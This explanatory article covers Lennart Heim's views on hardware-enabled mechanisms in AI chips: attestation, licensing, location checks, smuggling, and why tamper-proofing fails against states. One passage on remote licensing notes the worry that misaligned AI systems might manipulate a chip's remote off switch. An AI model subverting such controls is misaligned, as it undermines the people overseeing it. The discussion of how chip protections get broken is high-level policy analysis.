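# Lennart Heim on hardware-enabled mechanisms in AI chips and the limits of tamper-proofing

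## Who Lennart Heim is and what tamper-proofing means for AI chips

Lennart Heim is a researcher on semiconductors and AI policy who focuses mainly on compute, or computing power. The most advanced AI systems get their compute from thousands of specialised chips in data centres, and the United States restricts who may buy the best of these chips. Heim and other researchers have worked on a further step, building rules into the chips themselves so that a chip keeps following them after its maker has sold it. Heim has helped write such proposals and has also warned that whoever holds a chip can attack what is inside it. A tamper-proof chip would remove that concern, but nobody knows how to make one, so the debate is about how close a real chip can come to being tamper-proof, and against which attackers.

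Heim trained as a computer engineer at RWTH Aachen in Germany and ETH Zürich in Switzerland, and co-founded Epoch, a group that measures trends in machine learning. According to Lawfare's contributor page *Lennart Heim*, Heim later worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation with roots in Oxford. Heim led its work on compute governance, which means using control over computing power to influence who builds AI systems and how. Heim then worked at RAND, an American think tank, from January 2024 to December 2025, according to RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, an interview about Heim's sideline as a forecaster. Heim led RAND's compute team and taught AI policy at its graduate school. As of December 2026, Heim works independently in Washington, DC, advises governments and AI companies, and is an adjunct fellow at GovAI.

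### Why regulators look to chips

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, but the chips that provide compute are physical objects. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) based their case for governing AI through compute on four properties that more or less follow from this: compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

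Compute is detectable because large AI projects often need thousands of chips in one cluster, inside a data centre that draws a lot of power and is hard to hide. Few organisations can pay for such a building. In a June 2023 interview on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Heim guessed that fewer than 100 actors worldwide, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months at a time. The industry has grown enormously since then, so the guess is surely too low now, but a regulator could cope with a list several times as long.

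Excludability is the simplest of the four. A seller can refuse to hand over a chip, and two people in different places cannot both own it.

Compute is also quantifiable. The number of operations in a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed the software achieves, times the length of the run. For example, 1,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of full speed for sixty days, perform about 2 × 10^24 operations. An outsider can estimate this without seeing the data or the model. Heim made a similar point about cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet. They know how many chips a customer used and for how many hours, because that is how they bill, though they generally cannot see what the customer runs. Heim thought this usage information alone "gets you a long way".

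A handful of firms dominate chip design, fabrication, and the production of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. For a security feature in a chip, this concentration may be the supply chain's most important property. If the leading designer adopts the feature, it reaches a large share of the world's AI chips within a product generation or two, and no regulator has to persuade the thousands of companies that buy them.

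However, excludability largely ends at the point of sale. A government can stop a shipment, but it has much less control over a chip that is already in a foreign warehouse. Heim said in the interview that a cloud provider can cut a customer off at any time, whereas once a chip has left the country, "I'm having a way harder time." Rules inside the chip are meant to preserve some of the seller's control after the sale. One version of this idea appears in the Chip Security Act, which Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) described as then moving through the US Congress. The bill would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations, mainly because of concern about diversion to China.

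Governing compute gives only partial control over AI. Sastry and colleagues listed obvious ways it could fail: better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, some dangerous models need little compute, and controls give their targets a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply chain. Heim claimed only that governing compute "buys us a couple of more years". For that purpose, a chip's protection can be useful even if an opponent will eventually break it, provided it holds for as long as the chip is worth controlling.

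### Rules inside a chip

A hardware-enabled mechanism, or HEM, is a security feature in an AI chip or related hardware that enforces, or helps enforce, a rule on how the chip is used. Some HEMs would act directly, for instance by slowing a chip whose licence has expired, while others would only provide evidence, such as a rough location, and people would decide how to respond. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses the term only for mechanisms in data-centre AI hardware (CNAS, 2024). Sastry and colleagues similarly use "AI chips" to mean high-end data-centre chips, and they recommend excluding small-scale computing from such controls, so laptops and games consoles are not the target.

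Much of a HEM would consist of firmware, the low-level software stored on a device to run its hardware. Makers can usually update firmware, and need to, because rules change and engineers find mistakes. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* describes flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a design in which a processor in the device enforces rules offline and authorised parties revise those rules through firmware updates. Its developers demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024, though according to the essay, the design was not ready for deployment.

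An attacker can also use the update channel to load firmware the maker never approved, which can remove the rule without altering the silicon. The usual defence is a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but that anyone can check with the matching public key. The chip accepts an update only if the maker's signature on it is valid.

Signatures are also the basis of remote attestation, a signed report from a chip that lets a distant party check what the chip is and what software it runs. In a typical scheme it works like this:

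1. During manufacture the chip receives its own secret key, and the maker issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts up, it computes a short fingerprint of the firmware it has loaded. A change to the firmware changes the fingerprint.
3. The distant party, perhaps a regulator or a cloud customer, sends the chip a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the random number and the fingerprint together and sends back the result.
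5. The distant party checks the signature against the certificate and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. The random number shows that the report is new and not a recording of an old one.

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, traces the demand for such checks to a desire that predates AI policy, for assurance that software runs unaltered on a chip. Cloud computing made this concern more pressing, because the company that operates a rented machine has privileged access to the software on it. AI governance faces a similar problem, because the party under suspicion has physical access to the hardware.

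An attestation report identifies the chip and its firmware, but even when everything works, it does not by itself reveal what a user is computing or whether the chip is in Texas or Shenzhen. A designer who wants those facts must add something to measure them. The report can also be trusted only if the chip's key stays secret, because the distant party sees only a signature, and one made with a stolen key looks just like a real one.

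The iPhone already works on several of these principles. It starts only if its system software carries Apple's signature, so an owner cannot simply install a different operating system. Apple also ties each Face ID camera to one handset. If a repairer moves the camera to another phone, Face ID does not work there until someone pairs the two with Apple's tools. A company can therefore sell a device and still control which software and parts work with it, and designers of AI chips want roughly the same control.

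Heim brought up the iPhone in the 2023 interview mostly as a caution. Policymakers "just always love hardware", Heim said, and tend to assume that it will work, but the iPhone took "years of work" to become as secure as it is now. Heim advised reusing existing mechanisms wherever possible, much as programmers are told not to write their own encryption. The comparison also calls for care because most people who buy an iPhone don't want to defeat its security, while someone who has smuggled restricted AI chips might very much want to defeat theirs.

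### Four words for a locked box

Writers on chip security use four similar words for protection against interference. The differences are easier to see with the example of a thief who wants a secret key kept in a sealed box. In a chip, the key is a long number held in the circuitry and used to sign attestation reports. A thief with a copy could sign a report falsely stating that a chip isn't running forbidden software.

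Suppose first that the box has thick steel walls and an excellent lock. It is tamper-resistant, meaning hard and expensive to alter or read out. With skill, good tools and perhaps several weeks, the thief can still get the key, and the owner may never find out.

Something is tamper-evident if an inspection or remote check can show that someone has interfered with it. A cardboard box with a numbered paper seal is easy to open, for example, but opening it tears the seal. The owner will discover a theft at the next visit, if the owner does return and the thief can't forge the seal.

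A tamper-responsive box reacts to interference. For example, a fine wire in its walls can connect to a circuit that erases the key when anything cuts the wire, so a thief who breaks in finds nothing. Banks use such devices to protect the keys behind card payments. The drawback is that false alarms will occasionally erase an honest owner's key, or disable a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars, because the owner dropped the device.

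A tamper-proof box is one that no thief can open with any tool in any amount of time. No known device meets that standard, so the word is best kept for the ideal. People who call a chip "tamper-proof" usually mean that it has some of the other three qualities, to an unstated degree.

A device can be tamper-resistant, tamper-evident and tamper-responsive all at once, and the better ones are. How much of each quality a policy needs depends on what would happen after a break-in. If a government could punish tampering by refusing to sell any more chips, good evidence might be enough, and resistance could be fairly weak. If the first successful theft would do lasting harm, evidence comes too late, and the chip needs resistance, or a response that works every time.

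Many attacks do not require drilling or sawing into the box. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls for protection against "non-intrusive" attacks as well as physical ones. A non-intrusive attack leaves the package whole, so a wire in the wall would not detect it. The attacker might exploit a mistake in the firmware, or record tiny changes in the chip's power use while it works with the key and calculate the key from them.

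### Who the attacker is

A claim that a chip is tamper-proof means little unless it specifies the attacker. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists protection against well-resourced actors, potentially up to and including states, among the field's open problems. A state-level attacker is a government, or a group with its backing, that can devote far more money, expertise, equipment and time to an attack than an ordinary criminal can. It can buy a hundred identical chips and ruin ninety of them to learn how to open the rest. It can also give the job to a national laboratory and wait for results.

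Such an attacker may also have custody, meaning physical possession of the chips. A government whose companies have imported the chips can put them under a microscope whenever it likes, without local police intervening, whereas a hacker who rents time on a cloud machine can try only software attacks.

Some people who would break a chip's rules don't fit this description. A reseller who diverts a few servers through a shell company wants a quick profit, and fairly simple protection might deter them. But the chips may end up with a buyer who has a state's help. Since the controls now under discussion in Washington mainly target China, designers cannot treat a state-level attacker as an unlikely worst case.

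### Where Heim has written about this

Heim's work on the subject is spread over a few texts, some of them co-written. He discussed it at length and off the cuff in an interview with 80,000 Hours in June 2023. In January 2024 RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, with Heim as fourth author. Its subtitle refers to technical solutions that would exempt items from two entries in the US export rules, 3A090 and 4A090, which cover advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. A chip with the right mechanism might be safe to sell where the government would otherwise forbid the sale, so such mechanisms could be used to loosen export controls as well as tighten them.

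The 2024 blog post "Considerations and Limitations for AI Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms" is the most direct statement of Heim's own views, and much of it concerns what hardware adds to software. A RAND report from June 2025 records a group's discussion at a workshop on hardware-enabled mechanisms.

The paper by Sastry and colleagues came out on 14 February 2024. It has nineteen authors, and Heim is one of the eight primary ones. In a note on the first page, they warn that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. They also say they disagree considerably about which of the policies they describe, if any, would be desirable. Those policies include physical limits on the links between chips and remote enforcement through hardware. Helping to describe them is therefore no evidence that Heim wants governments to adopt them.

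## What chip controls would do and what hardware adds to software

Sastry and colleagues describe four ways to use compute to enforce rules on AI developers. Regulators could limit how many chips work together, make chips depend on a renewable licence, require several parties to approve a large training run, or have cloud companies enforce conditions on their customers. They call this kind of enforcement "highly speculative" and present the ideas as directions for research, since nobody has shown that they would work or withstand attack. The four methods differ widely in how much special hardware they need, and the cloud version needs none.

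### Four ways to enforce a rule

Limiting the links between chips is the bluntest of these ideas. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a chip that can exchange data quickly with only a few others is of little use. Each chip would communicate at full speed within a pre-authorised group and much more slowly with anything outside it. Kulp and colleagues call such a group a fixed set in their RAND working paper. The US Commerce Department had asked the public for ideas along these lines, to stop buyers from combining large numbers of restricted chips to train powerful models.

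Suppose a developer splits the training of a model with 70 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) among many fixed sets of chips. In the simplest arrangement, the sets must share their corrections to the parameters after every step. At two bytes per parameter, that is 140 gigabytes. A link that carries 100 gigabytes a second needs about 1.4 seconds, but one that carries 0.1 gigabytes a second needs 23 minutes. With the slower link, a run of 100,000 steps would spend more than four years on communication alone.

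Developers can respond by compressing the corrections or sharing them less often. Sastry and colleagues warn that progress on these methods could let a developer spread one training run over several data centres, and they treat the right speed limit as an open research question. A fixed set also does less to restrict the use of a finished model, because running one copy typically takes far fewer chips than training the model did.

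Software could impose the same limit where someone trustworthy runs the data centre. A cloud company, for instance, can already restrict how its customers' machines communicate. But an owner who holds the chips can change the network settings or replace the switches, so a limit on that owner has to be built into the chip.

Remote enforcement by licence would let a regulator withdraw permission after a sale. Today's export controls mostly target countries and organisations, because governments can't reliably see what a buyer does with a chip. A licence could instead depend on how the buyer uses it. In the RAND working paper this appears as offline licensing, "offline" because the chip needs no permanent connection to whoever issues the licence. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a regulator could renew the licences while the chip's maker administers them. One licence might run like this:

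1. A company in Malaysia buys a chip, and the regulator approves it for 90 days. The maker writes a short file with the chip's serial number, its allowance and a fresh random number that the chip has generated, then signs the file.
2. The company loads the file. A small security processor on the chip checks the signature and both numbers. The random number prevents the company from loading the same licence twice.
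3. The chip runs at full speed and uses up its allowance. Since the owner controls the server's clock, the chip might count its own processing cycles instead of days. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, 90 days of continuous running is about 1.2 × 10^16 cycles.
4. Before the allowance runs out, the company applies for another. The regulator may first ask for an inspection or a location report.
5. If the regulator refuses, or the company has quietly sold the chip and never applies, the count reaches zero. The chip then stops or slows down until someone loads a valid licence.

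Licensing is attractive because the new owner of a missing chip has to come to the regulator, so the regulator doesn't have to find the chip. However, anyone who stole the signing key could license any chip, and anyone who blocked renewals could shut down an honest company's data centre. Sastry and colleagues add that attackers, or even misaligned AI systems, might manipulate a remote off switch. They think such mechanisms may be warranted only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

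None of this strictly requires new hardware. According to a footnote in the paper, higher-level software could enforce rules across a data centre, and many cloud providers already run something similar. Software would be enough if the operator cooperates or fears the law more than it wants the extra computing.

Under multiparty approval, chips would begin a large job only after every designated party had signed it. Those parties might include a regulator, an independent auditor or an international body. The paper compares this to permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorised person to open.

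The difficulty is in deciding what to sign, because the parties need to know enough about a training run to judge its risk, while the developer has good commercial reasons to keep the details secret. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing anything else, might help with some of this. They would not settle who should have a veto, and Sastry and colleagues worry that a veto meant for dangerous projects would also block useful ones. A cloud company's job scheduler could require several signatures without any change to the chips. Special hardware matters when the developer owns the data centre and could bypass the scheduler.

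Cloud providers can enforce rules through software and contracts alone, an approach the paper calls digital norm enforcement. A provider might cap a customer's total compute, require audit results before a large deployment, or cut off access if it suspected a violation. But providers earn money by approving customers' requests, so the paper suggests that regulators set the conditions and providers carry them out. Customers can't open the chips because the provider keeps custody of them. The arrangement doesn't cover companies that own their hardware.

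### What the hardware is for

Sastry and colleagues expect hardware controls to be harder to tamper with than software ones. Advanced chips are difficult to modify for many of the same reasons they are very difficult to make. A hardware control is also part of the chip, so it keeps working after a resale, in any country, for as long as the chip lasts. Software controls are easier to change, which helps a regulator fix a badly drawn rule but also helps an owner remove it.

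Most real designs would combine firmware and hardware. In the licence example, firmware can do the checking and counting, and the maker can update it, while the circuitry protects the secret key and blocks unsigned firmware. The hardware part may be small. Its value depends on whether the owner can get around it, as users did with Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining with its gaming cards.

In the 2024 blog post on the limits of HEMs, Heim argued that people should temper their enthusiasm for them. He wanted the reasoning to start with a threat model (who might do what harm), then move to an assurance, and only then to a mechanism. An assurance is the specific claim that the mechanism should secure, such as "this chip is not in a larger cluster". Someone who starts with an appealing piece of hardware can easily end up with a mechanism that secures a claim nobody needs.

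Heim also stressed that no mechanism can distinguish good AI from bad. A chip performs much the same arithmetic whether the model will design medicines or weapons. The paper with Sastry also makes this point and describes what mechanisms might do instead, such as raise the cost of training, delay a deployment, or prevent chips from training models on biological data. Whether any of these is worthwhile depends on the threat.

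Each mechanism has to be compared with existing export controls. If a sales ban gives the same assurance more cheaply, the chip doesn't need a new feature. Heim identified two benefits specific to hardware. It can resist tampering if engineers build it well, and it can enforce a rule from the moment of purchase. Software that a buyer must install can't enforce a rule until it is installed, and a smuggler can choose not to install it.

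It is a lot to assume that engineers will build a hardware mechanism well. Heim advised Wiblin and Harris in 2023 to reuse existing mechanisms where possible. Attackers have spent years probing the security features in widely used devices, and makers have fixed many of the weaknesses they found. A new design has not had that testing, and if it has a flaw in the silicon, an update may not be able to repair it.

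A report on an April 2024 RAND workshop, where thirteen experts considered four options for HEMs, also suggests that simpler, narrower designs may be more feasible and more secure. This is plausible because a mechanism that checks one fact has less code to attack and less access to the owner's data. But a narrow design will fit fewer developers' systems. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls for mechanisms that adapt to different chips and cluster layouts, because developers don't all build their systems alike.

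### Chip smuggling, from threat to mechanism

Chip smuggling is a good test case for Heim's method because the threat is fairly well understood. An AI chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading AI supercomputers by the standards of early 2026. Such estimates are very uncertain because researchers have to guess how much smuggling goes undetected, but the problem itself is no longer in dispute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with its chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national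 security*).

The threat model here is a commercial smuggler, perhaps with a Chinese customer who has state support. A suitable assurance would be that the chip is still in a country where its licence allows it to be. For this purpose, the assurance doesn't need to cover what the chip computes.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export rules, currently relies on trade data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to buyers. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner that these methods catch smugglers, but too few. Location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise doesn't expect any system to stop smuggling completely. The goal is to find and break up large rings, so a check can be useful even if some smugglers evade it.

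Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet. Even a perfect location check would not detect this, because the chips never leave Malaysia. To counter it, a government needs to know who the customers are, which depends on cloud providers and the law.

### Checking where a chip is

The most promising way to locate a chip uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number to sign, as in remote attestation, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within two milliseconds of sending the number, the chip can be at most 200 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A reply from Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

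Congestion and indirect cables can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. An honest owner may fail a check and have to repeat it, but a smuggler gains nothing by slowing the signal. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to identify the building where a chip is kept.

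*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found that software-only location verification seemed feasible and relatively cheap to put on chips in the near future. Feldgoise and colleagues at CSET compared signal-delay checks with several other methods, including satellite positioning, video inspections and companies' inventory tools. They assessed whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and delay checks met these criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks did. Feldgoise still thought delay checks had serious limitations, and saw inspections as a useful supplement.

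These results favour Heim's preference for existing mechanisms, but "pure software" describes only the part that has to be added. Software can measure the distance to the device that responds, but the check also depends on hardware to protect a secret key that only the chip should hold. Recent Nvidia data-centre chips already have such keys for remote attestation. If a smuggler extracted the key and put a copy on a computer in Singapore, that computer would pass the test while the chip worked in Shenzhen.

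Nvidia already has software of this general kind, called Fleet Intelligence, which uses data from servers and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia introduced it in 2025, and it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would make the tool mandatory for neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Bloomberg described the wider overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026). Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia had given no start date.

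The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks by law. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill as introduced required restricted AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm the account. Still, Nvidia already tracks 100,000 chips, which would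 make it hard for the company to argue that tracking is impossible.

As of early December 2026 the bill is close to passing but is not law. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, a step that House and Senate leaders had already agreed on. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would make companies either track the location of the advanced chips they ship abroad or monitor them as inventory. Inventory tools failed CSET's test on security, so if the department accepts them, companies could comply with the law while giving investigators rather weak evidence.

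Even a good location check doesn't stop a chip from working. If a smuggled chip fails to respond, investigators get a lead, but the new owner can keep training models on it. An expired licence would stop the owner from using the chip. In August 2025 Nvidia argued that its products should not have kill switches or backdoors because hackers could exploit them, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Its later support for location software is consistent with that position, since software can report a chip's location without being able to disable it.

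### The case for new hardware

In CNAS's 2024 report *Secure, Governable Chips*, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers argued for going further. They proposed that data-centre AI chips carry a secure module to support operating licences and remote attestation. Like Heim, they saw value in existing features, and noted that chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple already had many of the necessary ones. But they thought these features needed hardening before a government could rely on them against capable adversaries, and wanted the US government to support that work.

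The best reason to start early on hardware controls is that a new chip takes years to design, and nobody can add a missing circuit to chips already sold. If governments wait until smugglers defeat the software checks, they will have to wait again for a new generation of chips, while the old ones stay in use. A licence built into the chip would also cover buyers who never install tracking software, whom Fleet Intelligence does not cover.

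Heim's caution applies most strongly to this kind of project, since a new secure module could have new flaws, but it doesn't rule out the research. A government could require location checks on existing chips now and pay for stronger hardware at the same time, as long as it didn't loosen export controls in reliance on a module that skilled attackers had not yet tried to break.

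## How far a chip can resist a state that holds it

Heim's doubts about chips in hostile hands come from a short argument, spread over a few answers in the 2023 interview that Wiblin and Harris published. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Attackers eventually break every protection.
2. Breaking one is always a matter of cost.
3. States will spend heavily to break the protections on AI chips, because they see a national interest in doing so.
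4. A policy that fails completely once someone breaks the mechanism should therefore not rest on the mechanism alone.

Heim said it would be wrong to install a mechanism and assume that it works, and that a limit on chips sold to China would be "worthless" if China got around it.

Heim offered "everything eventually gets broken" only as a rough take, and nobody can prove that every protection fails. Even if a protection will eventually be broken, it only needs to last as long as the chip is worth controlling. In *Part II* of a report on flexHEG, the rule-enforcing design mentioned earlier, Petrie and Aarne (2025) cite an Epoch estimate that chips stay useful for training leading models for about 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation comes out.

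### Nvidia's limit on mining

Heim's main example is a limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia placed on a gaming card, which first failed in less than a month. In early 2021, people mining Ethereum were buying up Nvidia's gaming cards. Mining meant repeatedly running a known algorithm that reads a card's memory in an unusual pattern. Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the drivers for its new RTX 3060, the software through which a computer operates the card, would detect attributes of the algorithm and cut mining speed by about half. According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, Nvidia also said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware would stop users from removing the limit.

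The GeForce RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021, and by mid-March Nvidia had accidentally undone its mining limit. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reported that a driver for developers and Windows testers lacked part of the limiting code. The card's signature check didn't block the driver because Nvidia had signed it. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people already had copies, and it had no expiry date. The damage was only partial because some other checks still worked and the driver ran on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux.

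Heim recalled this in the interview as an accidental firmware release, but reports from the time describe a driver. Heim's point still holds, because a signature shows who issued a piece of code but not whether they meant to release it.

Nvidia then repaired the limiter, but only for new cards. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* reported that cards shipped from mid-May 2021 would refuse the faulty driver. Owners of earlier cards could keep using that driver. According to HotHardware's *NiceHash Unlocks 100% Of NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 30 LHR Mining Limiter*, a seller in China did not need to break the limiter, because it offered desktop cards built from the laptop version of the chip, which had no limit.

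In February 2022 hackers broke into Nvidia's network. Nvidia confirmed on 1 March that the hackers had leaked employee credentials and some proprietary information, according to Reuters' *Nvidia says employee, company information leaked online after cyber attack* (2022). The hackers claimed to have the limiter's source code and said that "any developer with a good brain" could use the leaked files, according to ITPro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands*. In early May NiceHash, a mining software company, released a program that restored full speed on most of the limited cards. It soon got the remaining models to 90% of full speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

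Heim suggested that the stolen code helped people defeat the limiter. The dates make this plausible, but NiceHash kept its method secret, and reports from the time don't establish a link.

Heim drew two lessons from this. One is that a mechanism is much easier to build when its designers know exactly what it must detect. Ethereum mining was a single fixed algorithm, whereas AI models vary in size and structure, future models will differ again, and a developer can alter a training run to disguise it. Later research partly supports this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. But those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody had systematically tested the classifiers against customers trying to fool them. The lesson matters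 less for offline licensing or a fixed set, since neither depends on identifying what the chip is computing.

The other lesson, that security is hard, applies to every mechanism. Miners had fairly little to gain from breaking Nvidia's limit. Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 without the limit earned about $5 a day, so the limit cost a miner perhaps $900 a year per card, whereas an AI chip can cost $30,000.

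Still, the mining limit is weak evidence about a well-protected chip, because it was mostly software and Nvidia designed it to deter miners, not intelligence agencies. Enclaves are a better test. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that is meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner, and Nvidia's recent data-centre chips have a version of it. In 2025, *WireTap* and *Battering RAM* described physical attacks that defeated Intel and AMD enclaves.

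This was less surprising to specialists than it may sound. Ansari notes that enclave makers generally do not promise to stop sophisticated physical attacks. A year earlier, in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, Bellemare (2024) had asked what it would take to build enclaves that could withstand them. The RAND working paper that Heim co-wrote similarly noted that the security features of Nvidia's H100 chip "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack", and called for more research on keeping mechanisms secure when an adversary has the chip.

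*TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, an essay on the forum of the cryptocurrency research group Flashbots, is more hopeful. It attributes the 2025 attacks to a lack of demand for highly secure enclaves, because the technology to prevent such attacks has long existed. Intel's enclaves once had a defence that checked memory for interference, but it slowed the processor down and Intel dropped it. This is a good reason not to treat the attacks as proof that strong hardware is impossible. But AI developers also pay for speed, so the same pressure would act on AI chips unless a government insisted on security or paid for it.

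*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) accepts that most hardware can't yet support full governance on the chip, but it describes protecting model weights (a model's learned parameters) as achievable on current hardware. That may be true against thieves who attack over a network, but after the 2025 attacks it is hard to believe of a state that has the chips in its own laboratory.

### What a break costs

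Heim said of the mining limit and of security in general that breaking a protection is "always a matter of cost". In a separate answer, Heim said there is probably a way to listen in on iPhone conversations, but "it just costs you $100 million". That figure was a passing guess and should not be used as an estimate for AI chips, but it illustrates that a high cost protects most people, though not everyone. Nobody will spend $100 million to listen to an ordinary owner's calls, but a president should be more careful.

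For chips, the total price matters less than how it grows with the number of chips. Heim distinguished between an exploit that an attacker can spread by updating the firmware on every chip and one that requires going to each chip to "etch something away with a laser". The total cost in either case is

total cost = F + n × v

where F is the one-off cost of finding the break, v is the cost of applying it to one chip, and n is the number of chips. If each unlocked chip is worth w to the attacker, the break pays when n × w is larger than the total cost. That happens when n is greater than F / (w − v), provided that w is greater than v.

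Suppose an unlocked chip is worth $30,000. All the figures here are invented.

| | Break that spreads by update | Break that needs work on every chip |
|---|---|---|
| One-off cost, F | $50 million | $20 million |
| Cost per chip, v | $10 | $20,000 |
| Pays above | about 1,667 chips | 2,000 chips |
| Total cost for 100,000 chips | $51 million | about $2 billion |

The two breaks start to pay off at nearly the same number of chips, but the update is far cheaper at scale. With 100,000 chips, it costs the attacker $510 a chip, while the laboratory work costs $20,200. If the laboratory work on each chip cost $35,000, it would never pay off, however many chips the attacker had.

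However, a state may value a chip well above its market price, particularly if nobody will sell it one. If the chip is worth $100,000 to the state, work costing $20,000 a chip pays off with more than 250 chips, instead of 2,000. Even work costing $35,000 a chip pays off with more than about 308. But a state that can rent the same computing power abroad for a small premium has less reason to open its own chips.

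Time also limits an attack that must be repeated on every chip. If a laboratory had fifty workstations and each chip took two days, it could unlock about 9,000 chips a year. Unlocking 100,000 would take eleven years, by which time most would be obsolete. Ansari argues that probing or editing thousands of chips one at a time is "economically implausible even for highly capable actors". With the invented figures used here, whether that is true depends on v. At $20,000 a chip, a state might well do it if it could work fast enough.

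Ansari worries more about supply-chain compromise, in which a state inserts a backdoor during the chip's design, manufacturing or packaging. In the formula, this attack has a large F and a v close to zero, because every chip in the production run comes with the backdoor. The attacker also doesn't have to open anything.

The cost of an attack is small by a state's standards. If smugglers took 450,000 chips into China in two years, at $30,000 each, the chips were worth $13.5 billion. An attack with a one-off cost of $50 million would come to less than 0.4% of that. Heim's claim about national interest seems to hold wherever a break can spread by update. It is less certain where attackers must do skilled work on every chip, and a good design should try to make that work necessary.

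### Designs that aim to withstand states

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the flexHEG researchers Petrie, Aarne and colleagues aim for a device that resists tampering "even from state-level adversaries", so that rival governments could rely on it to check each other's promises about AI. They had published an *Interim Report* on the same idea in August 2024.

In their design, each AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a simpler chip called the guarantee processor. All data going in or out passes through the guarantee processor, so it can check what the AI chip is doing, sign a report about it or block it. If someone interferes with the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs reports. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. The designers keep this circuit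 apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. They call the enclosure "tamper-proof", though they describe a tamper-responsive one.

Two other features address problems that Nvidia had with its mining limit. The guarantee processor could require a firmware update every three months or so and stop the chip without one. A faulty version would then expire instead of circulating indefinitely, unless the fault also let users turn off the requirement. The design would also be open source. Attackers could study it, but its security wouldn't depend on secret code that hackers might steal.

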